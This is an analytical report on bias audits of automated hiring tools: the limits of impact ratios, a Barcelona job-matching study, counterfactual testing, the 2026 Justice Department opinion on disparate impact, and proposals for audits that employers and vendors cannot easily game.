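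| Unusual or unexplained data period | Someone may have chosen it for its result | That anyone did |
| More people unknown than counted | The ratio could be far from the true one | Whether it is too high or too low |
| Ratios above 1 | The auditor didn't use the city's comparison group | Whether the tool treats groups unequally |
| Rates that don't match the counts | There is rounding or an error | Which figure is wrong |
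| A ratio below 0.8 | A gap in the auditor's data that deserves a closer look | That the gap isn't due to chance, or that it is unlawful |
| "Passed", "clear" or "free of bias" | At most, that the tool met the auditor's criteria | That every ratio is above 0.8, or that the tool is fair |

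## What an impact ratio says about discrimination

Even a published audit with none of these warning signs may not show whether the tool discriminates. That depends on whether outcomes differ between groups, whether the tool causes the difference, and whether the needs of the job justify it. An impact ratio is evidence only of whether outcomes differ. A tool can reject qualified applicants from one group and still have a ratio of 1.00, or make no mistakes and have a ratio of 0.38.

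### Two ratios that mislead

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The tool picks 40 people from group A, all of them qualified. It can't tell which applicants in group B are qualified, perhaps because its developers had few examples from that group, so it picks 40 at random. On average, 20 of those are qualified.

Now suppose a clinic hiring Spanish interpreters uses a tool that passes everyone who speaks fluent Spanish and rejects everyone else. Of 100 Hispanic applicants, 80 are fluent, compared with 30 of 100 non-Hispanic white applicants.

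| Group of 100 applicants | Qualified | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 40% | 1.00 |
| Interpreters, Hispanic | 80 | 80 (100%) | 0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Interpreters, white | 30 | 30 (100%) | 0 | 30% | 0.38 |

An impact ratio can be a perfect 1.0 even when qualified people from group B pass half as often as qualified people from group A. It can also be far below four-fifths for white applicants even when every fluent applicant passed.

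A group's selection rate is

*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*,

where *q* is the share of its applicants who are qualified, *t* is the share of qualified applicants who pass, and *f* is the share of unqualified applicants who pass. For group A this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40, and for group B it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. In group B, the unqualified people who pass exactly make up for the qualified people the tool misses. The interpreter tool has the same *t* and *f* for both groups, and its ratio is low only because *q* differs.

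The unfair tool can do further damage after hiring. If the employer hires all 80 people, half of the group B hires will struggle with the job and none of the group A hires will. A manager could easily conclude that group B's applicants are weaker, although the two groups were equally qualified. A model retrained on those performance records would make the same error.

An auditor could catch the problem by comparing *t* between groups. Fairness researchers call the difference in *t* the equal opportunity difference, and here it is 40 percentage points. But the auditor would need to know who was qualified. Employers see how well people do a job only if they hire them, and they often judge performance by supervisors' ratings, which can also be biased.

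### Where a gap comes from

Suppose a tool passes 75% of applicants with experience and 25% of those without, whether they are men or women. Of 100 men who apply, 80 have experience, and of 100 women, 40 do. The tool passes 65 men and 45 women, an impact ratio of 0.69, even though men and women with the same experience pass at the same rate.

Even if male and female applicants differ in experience, the tool may have helped cause the gap through the weight it gives to experience. A tool that ignored experience could have passed men and women at the same rate. Comparing only applicants with equal experience is fair if the job needs that experience. But if a beginner could learn the job in a week, that comparison would hide the effect of screening for experience the job hardly requires. An auditor therefore needs to know something about the job to settle what caused a gap.

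### What the calculation leaves out

The audit covers only people who applied. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites several experiments on who sees job ads. In one from 2015, women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs than men did. In another, fewer women than men saw ads for careers in science and technology, even though the advertiser had not targeted either sex. An employer whose ads reach few women can still have an impact ratio of 1.00 for the women who apply.

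The audit ends at the tool's output. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and a recruiter then interviews 30 of those men and 15 of those women, the audit shows an impact ratio of 1.00 even though women get half as many interviews. The audit's tables also don't show whether the same people are rejected wherever they apply.

The required tables also omit age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the most prominent lawsuits over hiring software, a court gave preliminary approval for older applicants nationwide to pursue age claims over algorithmic screening together. The city could add age bands to the tables fairly easily if employers collected ages. Disability would be harder to add because a single ratio for all disabled applicants would average over different barriers. For example, a timed video game might exclude people with a hand tremor, and a voice analysis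 might exclude people who stammer. Many people would also not disclose a disability to an employer.

Finally, the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts performance. A review of 18 vendors of hiring assessments by Raghavan, Barocas and others, summarized by Galdón-Clavell, found that the vendors' validation practices varied substantially. Tools trained on a company's current employees, like those of pymetrics, favor applicants who resemble those employees. That resemblance may be a reasonable proxy for ability, but the tools can also favor applicants for other traits the employees share.

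### An audit of a whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell, who works at the audit firm Eticas, tried to examine much more of the process in a job-matching service run by Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy. An analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, searches the commercial recruitment platform TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer then interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides whom to hire.

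The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy to the final decision, and looked for ways bias could enter at each one. The study also compared the candidates with Barcelona's labor force and calculated shortlisting rates by sex within salary bands, contract types, age groups and other categories.

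Overall, men and women seemed to do about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's. The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Type of vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
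| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. Some sectors had larger gaps. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.46. In healthcare, men did worse than women. Women were 70.7% of those matched and 75.6% of those shortlisted, so men's impact ratio was about 0.78.

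A selection rate would miss some of the disparities because it counts a match with a badly paid job the same as a match with a well-paid one. Women's profiles were matched to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men's. Women had the lower average in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the gap was statistically significant in 12.

The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Older people may not have registered, or analysts may have filtered them out, since TalentClue lets users filter by age and sex and nobody recorded which filters were used. Someone may also have removed them from the dataset. An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for a group with no records, so a standard table wouldn't show that the group was missing.

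Results for small groups are less certain. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates (3.51%). At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but it lists 242 such candidates. Since 0.077% of 242 is less than one person, either the two figures count different things or one of them is wrong.

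The study is better evidence that gaps existed than of what caused them. It had no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not list gender. TalentClue did not disclose its matching method even to the agency, and analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the available data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The figures on hiring are also weak because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

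Audits under New York's Local Law 144 measure whom a tool advances, not whom the employer finally hires, and auditors don't have to decide whether the tool discriminates. Galdón-Clavell therefore goes too far in arguing that an audit limited to overall hiring rates, like those under the law, would have found the system non-discriminatory. An overall shortlisting ratio might also have shown a problem. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If about half the candidates were women, women's impact ratio was roughly 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points, for a ratio of nearly 0.9. But the law doesn't require ratios by salary or contract type, so an audit in 2022 could easily have missed the gaps for full-time and better-paid jobs.

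### Testing one decision at a time

An auditor with access to the software can test directly whether it responds to an applicant's race or sex. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a method for doing this. The auditor scores an applicant, replaces the applicant's protected characteristics and close proxies for them with those of the most successful group, and scores the altered application. The shift is

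Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′),

where *s* is the tool's score, *x* is the real application and *x*′ is the altered one. The auditor flags the decision if one version passes the cutoff and the other doesn't.

Suppose the cutoff is 60. One woman scores 57, and the same application scores 63 with a man's details, so the shift is −6 and her sex changed the result. Another woman scores 30, and her application scores 42 with a man's details. Her shift of −12 is larger, but the tool would have rejected her either way.

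This kind of test can detect the unfair tool in the example with groups A and B, if the tool can recognize which group a person belongs to. The tool rejected 30 qualified people from group B, and about 24 of them would have passed if it had treated them like members of group A. It would also have rejected about 24 of the 40 people it picked from group B: all 20 unqualified people and about four of the qualified ones. These errors cancel out in the impact ratio, but the auditor would see about 48 changed decisions.

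Barach tested the method on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. A reviewer who checked only the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest would find 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if the reviewer chose cases by group. These results are weaker than they look because the paper grades the method against the method's own definition of bias, counting people as harmed if changing their protected characteristics would have reversed their rejection. The other dataset, on criminal defendants, did not concern hiring either.

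The paper also reports an average shift of +7.5 points for the privileged group in the census data, which is hard to explain. Replacing a privileged person's characteristics with privileged ones should change little or nothing, so the calculation may have used a different baseline from the one the paper describes.

The deeper difficulty is deciding which information to alter. Consider a tool that requires warehouse staff to be 180 centimeters tall. The tool passes if the auditor changes only the applicant's sex, because no decision changes, but it fails if the auditor treats height as a proxy for sex. The right choice depends on whether the job requires someone that tall, which the auditor can't determine from the software. Barach encountered a version of this problem. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because features labeled as merit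 were still correlated with protected characteristics.

Tests of single decisions give a rejected applicant evidence about their own case, which a ratio can't provide. They also show a reviewer where to start. Researchers have run similar tests on language models by changing the name on a résumé.

### What the law asks after a low ratio

A low ratio is at most the start of a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps in federal law. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.)

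1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact that serves its needs equally well.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court emphasized the need to identify a particular practice. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, while the company's other workers were mostly white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough, because many innocent causes could produce it. An audit of one tool is more useful evidence because it isolates one practice, but a pooled audit is less useful because its figures may describe other employers' applicants. The Court also left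 applicants with the burden of disproving the employer's justification, but in 1991 Congress required employers to prove it instead.

Employers have usually shown that a test is job-related through a validation study. The federal Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion-related validity** means that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. An employer might compare salespeople's test scores with their later sales.
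- **Content validity** means that the test is a fair sample of the job, such as a typing test for typists.
- **Construct validity** means that the test measures a characteristic the job requires, such as attention to detail in a proofreader.

Suppose two assessments predict sales equally well and cost the same, but one has an impact ratio of 0.65 and the other 0.85. An employer that learns of the second and keeps using the first could be liable, even though the first is a valid test.

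New York's audit covers only part of the applicant's initial showing. For this reason, Watkins and Chen object in *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact* to developers treating 0.8 as the legal test. Raghavan and Kim have made a similar criticism. A developer who adjusts a model until every ratio exceeds 0.8 may end up with one that chooses one group's applicants almost at random. Another might wrongly discard a valid test because its ratio is 0.75. Galdón-Clavell adopts Watkins and Chen's view of 0.8 as a benchmark and notes that EU and Spanish law prohibit indirect discrimination but set no equivalent number.

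### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested the opinion in February.

The opinion starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. By its reasoning, nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If a disparity alone can put an employer at risk, the employer will watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its decisions to reduce the disparity. The government would then be pressing employers to treat people differently because of race, which the government may not do itself.

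Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. Keeping the results risked a lawsuit over disparate impact, so the city threw them out, denying promotions to the people who had earned them. The Court held that throwing out the results was itself illegal, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable.

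The Office does not conclude that Title VII is void. It reads the law narrowly to avoid that result, treating disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's summary, that the Office declared disparate-impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional, is therefore too broad. The opinion limits liability in three ways:

- An employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
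- The applicant must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that works just as well. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

The Office argues that the Guidelines' rules on validation require far more than the law does and discourage employers from trying new hiring methods. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

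In its opinion, the Office accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so an impact ratio could still be evidence in such a case. The Office also leaves aside age discrimination claims, which fall under a different law, because age does not raise the same constitutional problem. Disparate-impact claims over age are therefore outside the current dispute, but New York's audits don't measure age.

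### The case for looking at outcomes

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that civil rights law applies the same test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, has also emphasized the risk of bias in AI hiring tools, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

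This argument is especially strong for machine learning. A court may be able to infer the motive of a person who writes a hiring rule, but a model may have learned from old records to mark down applicants with gaps in employment without anyone choosing that. If the law covers only cases where intent is likely, few such models will be at legal risk, however many qualified people they exclude. Bommasani and colleagues found large differences between groups at some positions even though the vendor had tried to remove them, so intent is a poor explanation for those differences. But they had no data on job performance, so their study can't show that the tool excluded better workers.

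Defenders can also point out that the doctrine protects everyone. Burrows writes that it covers qualified workers of all backgrounds, and the Office agrees that white and male applicants have the same protection as others. A white applicant rejected from a job stacking shelves for not speaking fluent Spanish could challenge that requirement.

A defender could say that *Ricci* already stops employers from discarding results merely because of race, so the law contains its own safeguard. The Office argues that New Haven threw out the exam even though it was not liable, which shows how strong the pressure is. Its opinion cites legal cases rather than figures, so it establishes that the pressure exists but not how often employers respond this way.

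The practical disagreement is about how much evidence an employer needs. If the model that penalizes gaps in employment had adverse impact, the Guidelines would normally require the employer to have data connecting those gaps to performance. Under the Office's reading, a plausible reason would probably be enough, such as a belief that people with steady careers stay longer. This is a very low standard for software that finds its own patterns, because someone can think of a plausible reason for almost any pattern after the fact. The Guidelines are burdensome to follow, but the Office could have proposed simpler evidence that a tool works instead of presuming that it does.

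The opinion also leaves employers unsure what to do with a bad ratio. Under it, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But an employer that refuses an equally good test with less disparate impact can still be liable. An employer that switches tests after an audit would be wise to record evidence that the new one works at least as well.

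### What is happening to the Guidelines

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order has already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement. It adds that the June opinion "isn't a free pass" for employers to stop monitoring their selection tools.

The Guidelines themselves had not been formally withdrawn by early December 2026. The EEOC's latest regulatory agenda lists their rescission among ten planned actions, but the National Law Review points out that the agenda is only a statement of intent. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that existing requirements remain in effect until the agency takes further action. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review,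 but no final rule seems to have followed. The Guidelines' record-keeping requirements still apply, and DirectEmployers reports that the government renewed its approval of them without change.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring and whose predecessor helped write the Guidelines, has already removed references to them from its regulations. The change took effect on publication, with 60 days for public comment. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

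Title VII would remain in force even if the Guidelines were rescinded. The Office's opinions don't bind the courts, so judges will decide how much of its reading to accept when applicants sue.

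## How to specify an audit that is hard to game

A regulator could fix much of the problem with bias audits without settling the dispute over disparate impact. New York lets employers, vendors and auditors make many choices after seeing some of the results. The regulator could make most of those choices itself before anyone looks at the data.

Gerchick and colleagues ended their study of 116 audits with ten recommendations for future laws, and Bommasani and colleagues drew four from the pymetrics data. Gerchick and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations would be hard to implement, and that even all ten would probably not be enough to make audits effective. Their study did not cover auditor independence. The best evidence on that comes from a trial with factories in India.

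### Which tools need an audit, and who must file

New York's definition depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders can't see. California and Colorado use different tests in their laws on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's privacy rules cover a tool only if the business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law covers tools that "make, guide or assist" a decision, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

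Suppose a recruiter reads every application and gives a software score the same weight as two other criteria. New York wouldn't require an audit, and California's rules probably wouldn't apply. Colorado's law would apply if the score affected who got an interview.

An audit requirement would be harder to avoid if it were based on what the software does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores as outputs of the technology it regulates. A hiring law could require an audit of any software that produces one of these about a candidate and passes it to the decision-maker, regardless of the employer's written procedures. This would cover some harmless tools, such as a typing test that reports words per minute, so the regulator would need a short list of exempt functions, such as scheduling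 interviews and converting file formats.

To settle disputes about influence, the October version of Colorado's draft rules would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A firm could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. This description comes from *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

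Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is reasonable, because if a tool and a recruiter each advance half of the applicants and ignore each other, they will still agree about half the time. But this error matters less in an audit law than in a law that imposes liability, because an employer wrongly covered by the audit law only has to pay for an unnecessary audit.

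Any definition will leave some employers exempt. Requiring them to file a declaration would solve the problem of null compliance, but only if outsiders can check who has to file. For example, the law could apply to every employer with at least 100 staff that advertises a job in the city. Each would file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, listing its hiring software and explaining why none of it is covered. An employer that filed neither would be in violation, whatever software it used. If only firms with AI tools had to file, outsiders still couldn't tell whether an employer that filed nothing was exempt or breaking the law.

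Some declarations would be false, so the regulator would need to check a random sample. If it inspected 100 employers that had declared themselves exempt and found that ten were wrong, it could estimate that between about 6% and 17% of all such declarations were wrong. Neither the Cornell students' search nor the State Comptroller's review could produce such a figure for New York. Vendors could also give the regulator confidential customer lists to compare with the declarations.

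The main drawback is that employers with no AI would have to file a form every year. The form could be short, and the size threshold would exempt small businesses from filing it, although those that used a covered tool would still need an audit.

### Fixing the data in advance

The regulator could prevent employers from choosing a favorable period by setting one period for everyone, such as all applications received in a calendar year, with the audit due by the end of the following March. An employer that started using a tool in September would report four months of data. However, the oldest records would be 15 months old at publication, and a vendor might have replaced the model since then. If an employer used two versions during the year, the auditor should report them separately when there are enough applicants for each.

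The next choice is how to group the applications. Because pooling can hide large gaps, Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. Many positions have too few applicants for this, so the rules need an order of preference:

1. A position with enough applicants gets its own table.
2. The auditor combines the employer's smaller positions with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares only people who applied for the same job.
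3. An employer with too few applicants overall joins a pool run by the vendor, analyzed in the same way, and reports what share of the pool it contributed.

Every application would belong to one of these analyses, so an employer couldn't exclude applicants from the audit by splitting one job into several small ones. The auditor could use test data only for a tool that nobody has used yet, and would have to run the actual tool on that data.

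The minimum number of applicants could be as low as the 30 used in the pymetrics study, as long as the report shows how uncertain each ratio is. A much higher minimum would exclude most small employers and give others a reason to collect less data.

Auditing each position separately would produce many comparisons. Employers in the pymetrics data hired for an average of 11 positions. With 20 comparisons per position, an audit would contain 220, and about 11 would be statistically significant by chance even if the tool treated everyone alike. The audit report should therefore begin with the combined ratio and correct the results for individual positions for multiple comparisons. A regulator with few staff could start with the positions that attract the most applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found that 23% of positions (presumably of those with adverse impact) accounted for 80% of the adverse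 impact on Black applicants, measured by applications.

Employers should also file their plan before the period begins, listing the jobs, the cutoffs and the method for combining small positions. They could still change their hiring practices during the year, but the report would have to list and explain every departure from the plan. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

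Finally, the regulator has to choose which groups the audit compares. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover more characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy, and to use standard categories that the regulator defines.

### What the published table should show

For tools that give scores, New York requires a ratio at the median score. A ratio at the employer's actual cutoff would be more relevant, but employers can improve it by lowering the cutoff. The regulator could therefore require ratios at the actual cutoff and at one or two standard cutoffs.

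Suppose 600 white and 400 Black applicants apply for a job, and another 150 people don't give their race. The employer interviews the top 20%. The regulator could require a table like this:

| | Top half | Top 20% (the cutoff in use) |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants who advance | 312 of 600 (52%) | 132 of 600 (22%) |
| Black applicants who advance | 188 of 400 (47%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.90 | 0.77 |
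| 95% confidence interval | 0.79 to 1.03 | 0.59 to 1.01 |
| People of unknown race who advance | 75 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Ratio if any of them could be Black | 0.76 to 1.06 | 0.59 to 1.04 |
| Shortfall in Black applicants | 20 | 20 |

A New York audit of this tool would report the 0.90 and the number of people whose race is unknown. It would leave out the 0.77, both ranges, and the unknown group's results. The first range, the confidence interval, allows for chance. The second allows for missing answers, with the white rate held fixed. Gerchick and colleagues suggest using the unknown group's results to narrow the second range. Without those results, it would run from 0.56 to 1.80 at the 20% cutoff.

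Employers would need to record the cutoff for each vacancy, or the last profile the recruiter opened if there was no fixed cutoff. This is more work than New York requires, but many applicant tracking systems could probably record it automatically.

Applicants may find seven rows of figures harder to use than one ratio, so the regulator could write a standard sentence for the top of each report, such as "At the cutoff this employer used, Black applicants advanced at 77% of the rate of white applicants, and chance could explain the difference." Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors reach a conclusion under published guidelines. Standard wording would also stop auditors from writing "passed" or "clear" by their own standards.

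### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In New York, the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could license auditors, limit how long they may work for the same client, or assign them and pay them from a common fund.

The Indian state of Gujarat tried licensing auditors and limiting how long they could audit the same plant. From 1996, highly polluting plants needed a yearly environmental audit from a certified firm. The pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, allowed each team at most 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less than the measurements cost to take. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response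 of Polluting Firms*, infer that some auditors never took them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants, for which they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying an average of 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
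- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' results. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
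|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put just below it | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passing readings in audits over the colleges' readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Plants that filed an audit in the first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit in the second year | 64% | 70% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations,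 mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It's weaker evidence for any single reform, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who is paid more but not checked could still accept a side payment, and one who is checked but relies on being chosen by clients could still profit from a reputation for leniency.

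The researchers caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, and hiring audits differ from pollution audits. Auditors in Gujarat fabricated readings, but a hiring auditor can mislead with accurate figures by choosing favorable data. Recalculating the ratios from the auditor's file would not reveal this, so a checker would have to draw its own sample from the employer's records. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that enforced them. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their utilities disconnected. New York sets no limit on impact ratios, so an honest audit puts less pressure on an employer to change anything.

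There may also be too few suitable auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors in their collection, and some of them may have advised the vendors whose tools they would have to audit. Better auditors wouldn't solve null compliance either. In the trial, the reforms made no statistically significant difference to how many plants filed an audit.

Employers could object that they couldn't shop for a lower price, and that a new auditor would need time to learn how the tool works. Repeat checks would also cost money, though perhaps not much. If a check cost half as much as an audit, checking 20% of audits would add 10% to the total. An auditor who distorted ten reports would then have an 89% chance of at least one being checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator that can't create a central fund could let employers choose their auditors and still run random checks, but the auditors would still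 have a reason to please their clients. Random assignment with central payment seems worth the trouble, at least for large vendors, where one audit may serve hundreds of employers.

### What the auditor can examine

An independent auditor still needs enough access to check what the client says. The options range from a file of results to the model itself:

| What the auditor can use | What it can check | What it can't check |
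|---|---|---|
| A results file from the client | The arithmetic | Whether the file is complete |
| The employer's logs | Missing applicants, actual cutoffs and how often recruiters overruled the tool | How the tool would treat applicants unlike those in the logs |
| Queries to the model | How the score changes when one detail of an application changes | Why the developer built it that way |
| The model's internals and development records | Possible causes of a gap, and alternatives the developer rejected | How recruiters use the scores |

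Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least have black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. They note that the same training data, training procedure or model design can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so auditors need access to the finished model to see how applicants will fare. Black-box audits also work for almost any software, can start before an employer uses the tool, and don't require the vendor to reveal its code. But they can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

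The results reflect how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the same model that employers use, and if the model treats the auditor's inputs like any others. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior. An auditor can test these conditions by drawing a random sample of real applications from the employer's logs, submitting them again, and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

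Auditors can rescore past applicants only if vendors keep old versions of their tools in working order. In the simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics couldn't score every applicant again because it had changed its infrastructure over the years. Auditors would also have to allow for tools that give slightly different scores each time, as those based on language models may do.

Businesses worry about trade secrets. Colorado's draft rules would give people access to the scores and rankings that a tool assigned them, and Crenshaw warns that competitors or fraudsters could use these to work out how a model operates. The risk is smaller when only an auditor bound by confidentiality sees the data, as under the EU's Digital Services Act. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a secure connection that lets auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's parameters. A vendor would still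 have good reason to object to an auditor that also advises its competitors, so the law should prohibit that.

### Questions the firm can foresee

An auditor learns much less from querying a system if the firm knows the questions in advance. Good answers to a fixed list show how the system handles those questions but may show little about how it handles others. A longer list doesn't solve the problem if the firm can predict the added questions too.

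The more flexible a model is, the less an auditor can learn from a fixed set of known questions. If a score is a weighted sum of five qualities plus a constant, an auditor can use the answers to six well-chosen questions to calculate the weights and the constant, and therefore every other score. A model with millions of parameters could give the same six answers and behave very differently on other applications.

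Random questions don't have this weakness. Suppose the scores the auditor receives differ from those in the employer's logs for a share *e* of all applications. If the auditor draws *n* applications at random, the chance of missing every discrepancy is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 1% of applications have discrepancies, a sample of 300 will miss all of them about 5% of the time. If 0.1% do, the auditor needs about 3,000 applications for the same assurance. These figures don't depend on how complex the model is, but they hold only if the firm can't tell which applications are in the sample before the model scores them.

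A vendor may object that a secret test is unfair, so the regulator can publish the method, the metric and the sample size, and keep only the selection of applications secret. Results from different random samples are harder to compare, so the regulator could also include some fixed questions for every vendor. It could then use the random part of the test to check how far to trust results from the fixed part.

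### A public registry

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place so that readers don't have to search employers' websites. They also recommend that each employer use a standard web address that includes the year, so that a new audit can't overwrite an old one. The US government already runs a similar registry, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, for audits of organizations that receive federal money.

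Each entry should be readable by software as well as by people, including those who use screen readers. It should include the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover. An identifying number for every dataset would also help readers tell when several employers had posted the same pooled analysis.

Employers could also be required to register a compliant audit before they deploy a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The audit of a new tool would have to use test data, which the employer would replace with real results after the first year.

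A registry would be one of the cheaper reforms, but it would also make tables that could identify people in very small groups easier to find. The public version of each table could hide counts below a set threshold, while the regulator and the auditor kept the full table.

Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to consider giving researchers access to the underlying data. Their own study depended on a vendor that chose to cooperate, and they acknowledge that publishing the results may discourage other vendors from cooperating. They point to the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to provide data to researchers. They also recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. With those records, an agency could look for people whom the same vendor's models reject everywhere and find out how many employers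 depend on one vendor.

### What should follow from a low ratio

New York attaches no consequence to a low ratio. A regulator could instead require an explanation, or let the ratio create a legal presumption that the employer would have to rebut.

Higher stakes make an audit more useful, but they also give firms more reason to manipulate it. In Gujarat, penalties for exceeding the pollution limit gave plants a reason to pollute less once the readings were reliable. Under the ordinary audit system, auditors reported readings just below that limit. If the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.80, many firms would probably publish ratios just above it.

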